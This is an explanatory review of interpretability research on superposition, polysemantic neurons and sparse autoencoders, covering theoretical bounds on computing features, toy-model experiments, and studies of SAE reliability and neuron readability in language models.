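*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use fewer neurons. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 on each and a constant of −1 added to the sum, so it activates when at least two of its features are present. A decoder reads the AND of "French" and "dog" by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

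For illustration, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each has a 10 percent chance of being connected to any given feature. About 100 neurons are then connected to both "French" and "dog", and a third feature, "question", is connected to about ten of those. The average comes out as follows:

| Features present | Average of the 100 neurons |
|---|---|
| French and dog | 1 |
| French, dog and question | 1.1 |
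| French and question | 0.1 |
| Two unrelated features | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the first two rows from the last two. Interference is larger for some pairs of features by chance, and it grows as more features are active, so the method depends on few features being active at once.

For a fixed number of active features, the width this construction needs grows only as a power of log d if each feature has its own input, and roughly as √d if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These formulas describe very large networks and are of little use at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the first formula includes a factor of log⁸ d, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

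Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all the ANDs readable. For each pair of features, the decoder adds the activations of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the others. So finding that a linear probe can read an AND from a trained model doesn't show that the model learned to compute it or uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why linear probes can read XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models.

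In a deep network, small errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by alternating the AND layers with layers that push nearly correct values back toward 0 or 1. They conclude that a network of width m can imitate a circuit of yes/no operations about m^1.5 wide, for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that activate few of the circuit's values at once. Shi and colleagues point out that the supporting argument is only a proof sketch. The outputs of GPT-2 small, an early language model, barely change when its activations move slightly, which Hänni and colleagues see as weak evidence of error correction.

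### Why computing takes more than storing

If only a few yes/no features are active at once, about log d′ dimensions are enough to store which of d′ features are present, so the number of storable features grows exponentially with width. But Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network of width m with a fixed number of layers can compute at most about m²/log m chosen features.

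The proof counts parameters. Suppose a network must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs, given the right weights. The order matters because later layers read each result from a particular place. Even a fixed set of pairs can be listed in d′! orders, and each order is a different function that needs different weights. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂(d′!) bits, or roughly d′ log₂ d′. A fixed number of m × m weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, contains only a constant times m² bits.

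A network with one million 16-bit weights, for example, has 16 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 870,000 ANDs. Recording which two of those ANDs are true on a particular input takes only 39 bits. Computing the ANDs takes more bits than storing their results because the weights must define every result for all inputs, not just one.

The random layers of Hänni and colleagues make far more than m² ANDs readable without breaking this limit. They always make the same complete set readable, so their weights don't have to specify a choice. The decoder selects which AND to read, using different reading weights for each one. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks that must be able to produce any requested list, so it doesn't rule out a smaller network for one particular, highly regular function.

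Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit. It computes any list of d′ ANDs without errors, using about √d′ × log d′ neurons, and its layers can be chained. But it assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by about k × 2^k × log d, which is roughly 290 million for k = 20 and a million inputs. The limit is also weaker if the outputs can be in any order, because its proof relies on their order.

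Explanations differ for why this construction does better than the m^1.5 of Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the construction's nearly quadratic capacity to its thresholds after each stage. Shi and colleagues reply that exact outputs can't be the whole explanation, because an approximate output with an error below 1/2 also becomes exact after a threshold. They stress that the two results concern different tasks, sparsity conditions and depths. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from the gap between storing and computing that networks probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

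### Feature channel coding

One part of Adler and Shavit's construction gives each output its own set of neurons, and Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for the same method in trained networks. They call it feature channel coding. Their introductory example computes x₃ AND x₆ in four steps:

1. The network assigns the AND a code, here neurons 4 and 10.
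2. Both inputs have weight 1 to those two neurons and weight 0 to all others. If both inputs are true, each of the two neurons receives a sum of 2.
3. Each neuron adds a constant of −1 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 if only one is.
4. The next layer reads the two neurons together.

Each output has a code, and every neuron in that code performs the same small computation. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each input instead has a random code that it uses in all its pairings. Giving each output a code works best when each input contributes to few outputs.

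When there are many ANDs, their codes have to share neurons. In the example, x₂ AND x₄ shares neuron 2 with x₇ AND x₉. If x₂ and x₇ are true and the other two inputs are false, neuron 2 receives a sum of 2 and activates, although neither AND is true. The other neurons in each code stay inactive. The average activation would then be 1/2 for a code of two neurons, but only 1/6 for a code of six. Longer codes are therefore less sensitive to a single overlap, but they also make overlaps more common.

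To see whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The target was true if at least one of eight two-input ANDs was true, and each input belonged to exactly one AND. The raw weights looked disordered, but when the researchers put the two inputs of each AND side by side and selected the neurons with positive output weights, they saw that the paired inputs had almost identical weights.

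They could then read the codes directly from the positive weights. The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for x₉ AND x₁₃ consisted of neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 was part of the codes for four ANDs. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs, shared only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produced a much weaker signal than inputs 3 and 11. Neuron 3, which has a negative output weight, counteracted that signal.

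The first-layer weights were enough to recover the formula. For each input, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of its weights and found the other input whose values correlated with them most strongly. In networks with enough training data to learn the task well, this almost always identified the correct partner.

This network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it is another case where neurons became polysemantic even though each AND could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping codes more often because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones.

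### Where the codes ran out

A second experiment used increasingly long formulas until training failed. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Each formula had 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. Each false example had at least one clause with three of its four inputs true, so false examples were hard to tell from true ones.

In all three sizes of network, errors began to build up when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. A simple count explains the timing. About half of the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of each neuron's 32 input weights were positive. A network with n hidden neurons therefore had about n/2 × 16 = 8n positive weights available for codes. Each neuron in a clause's code uses four of them, so with c clauses, each clause can have about

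8n / (4c) = 2n/c

neurons in its code. When c equals n, this is two. In the trained networks, errors appeared as the average fell to between 1.5 and 2 neurons per clause, and the number of clauses without any code neuron rose along with the errors. The networks did not switch to another method when the codes ran out.

Adler and colleagues say that these networks didn't really achieve superposition, since they began to fail at about one feature per neuron. That is far below the theoretical limit of roughly m²/log m. The count applies to clauses of four inputs and to this way of coding them, and networks trained on shorter clauses handled many more. Each network also trained on only 20,000 examples for at most 100 passes, so such a network might be able to compute more than training found under these conditions.

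### Do small trained networks compute in superposition?

Elhage and colleagues reported an early example of a trained network that computes with overlapping features. It had to output the absolute value of each sparse feature. Without sharing, this takes two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, but the network had fewer neurons than features. According to Shi and colleagues, it shared neurons among features, and some neurons inhibited outputs that others had wrongly excited.

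In a later and more controversial example, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output ReLU(fᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. Without superposition, the network could compute 50 outputs correctly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution would give, which they took as a sign that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

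Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network received its inputs through random directions that were not quite at right angles, and a connection around the hidden layer carried the resulting interference to the output. The hidden neurons were therefore effectively learning the target

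ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M mixes a little of each feature into the others' outputs. The network could lower its loss by fitting this linear mixture instead of computing additional ReLUs. Its advantage depended on the size of M and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed M. They could reproduce the general shape of the result from M alone, but not the full performance of the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs.

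Stefan Heimersheim, a coauthor of that critique, later helped find computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the connection around the hidden layer, so that the target was exactly ReLU(f). With the usual squared error, the network still learned only 50 of the 100 features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

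Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes large errors much more than small ones. Suppose a network can make an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, so the choice hardly matters. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error is clearly better. All the exponents above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect.

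The solution resembles the codes in the theoretical constructions. Each feature has a code of five to seven of the 50 neurons, which it activates, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving the activations that one feature produced onto the code neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. They also replaced all the weights with simplified ones determined by the codes and three numbers. This gave a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 26 times for the best method without shared neurons. Artificial codes with little overlap did about as well, so the particular codes that training found seem to matter little.

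When features share neurons, the network's outputs are systematically too low. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, where an exact ReLU would have 1. Reducing every output limits how much an active feature leaks into the outputs of the many inactive ones. The network has only one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would find the error correction that a deep network may need. Language models train on the probability they assign to the next token rather than on either of these two losses, and the experiment doesn't show which solution that objective favors.

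## Why did researchers turn from neurons to directions, and what did they gain?

Researchers found polysemantic neurons in real networks before they studied superposition in toy models. Between 2020 and 2024, such evidence led many researchers to stop reading neurons one by one and search for more meaningful directions in activation space.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1 and the weights between them. Many neurons seemed to detect a single thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but others did not. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Bricken and colleagues still cited it as a classic example of a polysemantic neuron in 2023.

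Another observation suggested a reason for such mixtures. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of having another pure car detector. Olah and colleagues argued that this mixing was not a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the network had already separated out cars in the earlier layer. They proposed that mixing saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish the two because cars and dogs rarely appear together. But a few neurons in one image network couldn't show how common such mixtures were.

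### Explaining neurons automatically

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to cover a whole language model in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Using only the explanation, a model predicts the neuron's activations on other passages.
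3. The score measures how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

They applied this to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because GPT-4 may have missed a pattern or failed to apply a correct explanation. High scores can also mislead, because Bills and colleagues tested explanations on a neuron's strongest activations mixed with random passages. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a rarely active neuron, this mostly tests whether the explanation distinguishes large activations from zero. Many neurons appear to respond to one thing when strongly active but also respond to other things when weakly active.

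### Looking for the neurons behind a known feature

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from known features and searched for the neurons that represent them. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the feature. They tested more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations, in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

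In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and the model represented a compound such as "social security" with a combination of these neurons. The first quarter of the MLP layers also had the large weight norms and negative biases that filter out interference in toy models. The researchers took this as a sign of much more superposition there than in later layers. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, although some features split into finer ones and others did not change.

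Such results depend on the examples used to train the probe. A probe trained only to separate politicians from random words may find a neuron that responds to people in general. One trained only to separate politicians from other people may find a neuron that responds to anything political. Gurnee and colleagues therefore thought that the available methods couldn't conclusively show that a neuron was monosemantic.

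### Why not train a network with readable neurons?

Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by training language models without superposition. In the most extreme version, only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and each has a different correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token.

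- If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty. In the other three contexts it has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is 3/4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron turns on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The neuron that mixes two contexts gives the lower loss. Language models are trained to minimize this kind of loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not make the models fully monosemantic. They decided to look for features in trained models instead.

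Researchers chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly because it is weak. Stronger methods, which refine their estimates over many rounds, might recover features that the model itself can't extract. An SAE's encoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as able to extract features as that layer is.

### Features in a one-layer transformer

The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one layer with 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion of its activation patterns and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

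One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No neuron behaved like this. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction had sizable entries for 27 neurons. Someone who studied only individual neurons would have missed the feature.

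To compare typical features with typical neurons, a coauthor scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scorer saw examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest, and rated each of 412 activation ranges on a 14-point rubric. The score reflected how specific the explanation was and how well it fitted the texts and the effect on the next token. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. The median activation range of a feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

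Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. The language model Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The human comparison used one rater from the research team and one very small model. It also doesn't show that superposition made the neurons unreadable.

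### Features in a production model

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and read the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

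The researchers also changed features while the model was running. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming errors. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

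For 82 percent of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the feature's, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) had not simply rediscovered neurons. The neurons could still be meaningful, because a direction in the residual stream can combine the outputs of many neurons in many layers. In an automated comparison of 100 features and 100 neurons, the features were clearly easier to explain on average.

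### Comparisons in image networks

More recent studies of image networks also favor directions, though not always because of superposition. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation in the activations they capture. A few components captured much of the variation and strongly affected the network's output. Participants in a user study also found the most important components easier to interpret than the most important neurons.

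A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, and the components are all at right angles to each other, so they can't separate features in superposition. The advantage of directions over neurons in AlexNet must therefore come from rotating the axes, as in the earlier example of a layer that mixed French and dogs without losing either.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with learned directions in experiments with 481 people, who gave 16,835 responses. The experiments covered 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, the researchers used the 300 images that activated it most to learn ten directions in its layer, then chose the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, which resembles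 an SAE but allows no negative numbers in the directions or their values.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine contrasting images, then decided which of two new images belonged with the first nine. This choice is easier when the first nine share a visual pattern than when they are a mixture of unrelated images. Participants did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

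The procedure may have favored the directions, because the chosen direction had to describe only the largest group among the images a neuron responds to, while the neuron had to account for all of them. Colin and colleagues also found that ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when they compared directions, a difference that was not apparent when they compared neurons. They attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, because its directions involved more neurons. But a rotation can also spread directions across more neurons, so the human results support learned directions more firmly than they support superposition.

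### Good scores on random networks

A readable direction is useful only if it reflects something the network learned. An SAE might instead pick up regularities already present in the text. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. They found many features that responded to a single token but could not make sense of most of the others.

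In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with larger models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, on versions of the same models with random weights, and on a control in which every token received new random numbers each time it appeared. They scored 100 features from each SAE by having a language model read an explanation of each feature and judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated it.

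In the largest model, scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, and the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, which agrees with the earlier one-layer result. Heap and colleagues suggest that the overlap arises because tokens follow similar statistics whether or not a network has learned from them, and a random network may preserve or even amplify that structure. They did not establish this explanation.

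In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computation, but the result doesn't show that features from trained models are artifacts either.

Chess provides a clearer test because the correct features are known. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves. Features from the best SAEs reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer and 0.98 for ordinary linear probes on the trained model. The SAEs captured information that the model had learned from the games, but less of it than the probes, which were trained for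 each property.

### Good scores with nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They started each feature in a random direction and kept its cosine similarity with that direction at or above 0.8 throughout training. The table compares these SAEs with fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B.

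| Test | Fully trained | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the country the model associates with Paris to Japan while keeping French as the language of Parisians. If an SAE passes these tests with mostly random directions, passing them doesn't show that it has found the model's own features.

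But a direction can stay "near random" and still learn a good deal. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The rest of each SAE also kept learning which inputs should activate which features.

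They ran a second experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 active per input. The SAEs had the same number of features and the right level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, one type of SAE reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance but found only three of the true directions. Another type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on every input, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK found 43 percent and the other three types found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common features.

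This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn the wrong features. However, the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not arguing against using them.

### What users of SAEs can answer

Bricken and colleagues gave one answer before these criticisms appeared, based on a feature's effects on the model's output. An SAE learns only from a layer's activations, not from what later layers do with them. If a feature that responds to Arabic script also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the match between what activates the feature and what it does can't come from the SAE's training. Claude's behavior also changed when researchers adjusted the bridge and error features, which supports the same argument.

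These experiments show that a direction affects the output in an understandable way, but not that the model uses it as a separate unit, since the nearly random directions of Korznikov and colleagues also allowed precise edits. A stricter test uses a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people receives something. In a 2025 study, Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing a limited number of SAE features could reproduce the effect of an activation from a different prompt. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

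Shi and colleagues also qualify the similar scores in the table. In two other layers they tested, the fact-changing scores of trained and restricted SAEs were all near 0.5, so we can learn little from the test there. Trained SAEs had a larger advantage, of 3 to 8 percent, when a probe could use five features instead of one. Training apparently improved how well features work together more than it improved the best single feature.

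SAEs do less well when the concept is known in advance. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting 500 named concepts in two Gemma models, and five methods that learned from labeled examples outperformed SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in situations where they might help, such as when data is scarce or mislabeled. Probes built on SAE features performed best on some datasets but did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. The remaining advantage of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, which Shi and colleagues note these comparisons didn't measure.

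### Splitting one feature into many

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and different choices give different features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they found that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A larger SAE had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

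Bricken and colleagues interpret this as increasing resolution. They suggest that the model has groups of closely related features, and that a small SAE summarizes each group while a larger one separates its members. The base64 example supports this interpretation, because the third feature followed a real distinction that nobody had specified.

But an SAE can split features even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues report an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data formed two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 features had a lower combined penalty for errors and activity than the best SAE with two features. So more specific features don't prove that the model makes finer distinctions.

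A related problem is absorption. Suppose the model has one direction, w₁, for "the word begins with S" and another at right angles to it, w₂, for "the word is *short*". The pattern for "short" is w₁ + w₂, and for any other word beginning with S it is w₁. Two SAEs can reconstruct both patterns perfectly:

| | Learned directions | Features active on "short" | Sparsity penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
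| Faithful SAE | w₁ and w₂ | Both | 2 |
| Absorbing SAE | w₁ and w₁ + w₂ | Only the second | 1 |

The absorbing SAE has the lower penalty, so training can produce it. Its feature for words beginning with S then does not activate on one of those words.

Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". Removing a different feature, which responded to "short", sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, and no other feature had a comparable effect. Someone who relied on the first feature to detect words beginning with S would miss such cases and could not tell from the reconstruction error.

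Absorption shows that the sparsity penalty can favor features that differ from the model's own. It isn't evidence against superposition, because the two directions in the example don't overlap.

### Differences between training runs

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same model should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of features appeared in more than one run. TopK SAEs were less consistent than older SAEs that use a ReLU and a penalty on activation size. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a practical way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

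Other comparisons found closer agreement. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different starting weights, then trained an SAE on each. Both SAEs had an Arabic feature, and the activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91, but the researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to study. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found a close match for 94 percent of features in an SAE with only 3,072 features. The studies used different models and different sizes and types of SAE, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

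In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what the inconsistent features contribute. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The consistent features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The inconsistent ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of how a text was written.

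Even these features were more than noise, because their directions changed from run to run but lay mostly within the same smaller subspaces. In the two-neuron layer for French and dogs, for example, the plane of activations stays the same whichever axes describe it, so two runs could agree on the plane and disagree on every direction in it. A description of one inconsistent feature may therefore be useless for the next SAE even though a description of the subspace would still hold. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined distinct features from several runs and obtained more consistent SAEs that explained as much variance.

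### What the features leave out

The features don't fully reconstruct the activation pattern. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the reconstruction from their main SAE, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. When they used an SAE with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty, the model kept 94.5 percent. They warn against treating these percentages as the share of the model they have explained, because each further gain requires many more features and not all features have a clear meaning.

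In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs reproduced at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the share of features that never became active in a sample of ten million tokens rose with the size of the SAE, from about 2 percent in the smallest to 65 percent in the largest.

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the unexplained part shrinks as SAEs grow. Shi and colleagues give their estimate for one layer of Gemma 2 9B as

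unexplained share of variance ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of SAE features. With 131,072 features the formula gives about 25 percent, and with eight times as many it gives 22 percent. The constant suggests that nearly 19 percent would remain however large the SAE became. It is an extrapolation, however, and a different method might explain part of the remainder. A sparse sum of single directions is a poor description of a feature that takes up several dimensions or is active on almost every input.

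Variance is also an unreliable guide to importance. In one case that Shi and colleagues cite, the direction with the most variance had no measurable effect on the model's behavior beyond the first token of a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. Conversely, a small unexplained part of the variance could matter a great deal.

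Researchers who trace computations through a model represent the part they can't explain as "error nodes". Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model using ten million learned features that connect several layers, and found that 39 percent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, still passed through error nodes. An auditor who sees no sign of a dangerous step among the features therefore can't conclude that the model did not take it, though the account of the other 61 percent may still be accurate.

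### Comparing networks that share features

Researchers also use activations to ask whether two networks, or a network and a brain, represent the same things. Representational similarity analysis, a common method, measures how similar each system's patterns are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these similarities between the two systems. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that superposition can make this comparison misleading.

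Suppose two networks each store four features in two dimensions, as two pairs of opposite directions. Network 1 puts French opposite dogs and music opposite code, while network 2 puts French opposite music and dogs opposite code. If only one feature is present at a time, a ReLU decoder can read all four perfectly in both networks. But inputs with opposite patterns in one network have unrelated patterns in the other. Across the six possible pairs of inputs, the correlation between the two networks' pattern similarities is −0.5, even though both networks represent the same features.

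Liu and colleagues calculated that if two networks store the same d independent features along random directions in m dimensions, and m is much smaller than d, their expected similarity is about m/d. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is about 0.1, whereas two networks with room for every feature could score 1. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only some of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more.

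The features can still be recovered in such cases. When Liu and colleagues trained decoders on the known features and compared the recovered values, the similarity returned almost to 1, as long as the networks had enough dimensions to recover the features. SAEs that had no access to the true features restored the similarity only partly.

In pretrained vision and language models, SAE features were also more similar across networks than raw activations were. This fits superposition but doesn't prove it. Two networks that process the same text could have similar SAE features simply because both SAEs respond to particular tokens, as the SAEs trained on random transformers did.

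## Can single neurons in language models be read after all?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximates the model it describes, and its features can change from one training run to the next. Neurons have neither problem. If most of them had short, accurate descriptions, researchers could often study a model's MLP blocks without training an SAE first. Several studies from 2026 conclude that most neurons in current language models do have such descriptions.

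These studies use different definitions of a neuron with one job. One is that the texts that strongly activate the neuron share a theme, another is that the neuron always works with the same other neurons, and a third is that its output promotes a single concept. The "John" neuron described earlier has two jobs by the first definition and one by the third.

### Circuits of about 100 neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how few of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons the model needs for a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should give "does" a higher score than "do". They measured the difference between the two scores.

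A circuit is a set of neurons that researchers select as responsible for a task. To test one, Arora and colleagues replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and calculated

faithfulness = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_full − S_none)

where S is the average score difference with only the circuit intact, with no neurons intact, and with the full model intact. If these were 4.6, 1 and 5, the faithfulness would be 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit's own activations and keeping the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

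They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. (A neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice.) Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs for two technical reasons. First, they used the MLP block's output, which is the sum of all its neurons' output vectors, so its coordinates are not neurons and have no special meaning. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated each neuron's influence with integrated gradients, which averages over several steps between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs with RelP,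 which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the current input. They tested every circuit on the original model, so the approximation only affected which neurons they picked.

A small circuit may still consist of unreadable neurons, since 200 of them could control a verb as well as 200 readable ones. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to readability, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers found small sets of neurons that encoded the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. But the researchers assigned the meaning to a set of neurons, so this result doesn't show that each neuron in the set is readable by itself.

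A much smaller study of Gemma-2-2B, *do we need sparsity afterall*, also found that the choice of which neurons to analyze matters. The neurons with the most causal influence often had stable roles, such as keeping track of an entity, but these roles did not show up when the analysis included all the active neurons. The project took only about 20 hours, and it is uncertain how far the result generalizes.

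### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata examined what the neurons of Qwen3-32B respond to, treating each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, which used GPT-4 to explain neurons, counted only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and definitions, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

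Cammarata's "one main job" can include responses that look unrelated at first. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and believes it explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons. Each new response resembles an earlier one, whereas a network using superposition can put two features on the same neuron simply because they rarely occur together. A researcher who knows one of those features can then infer almost nothing about the other.

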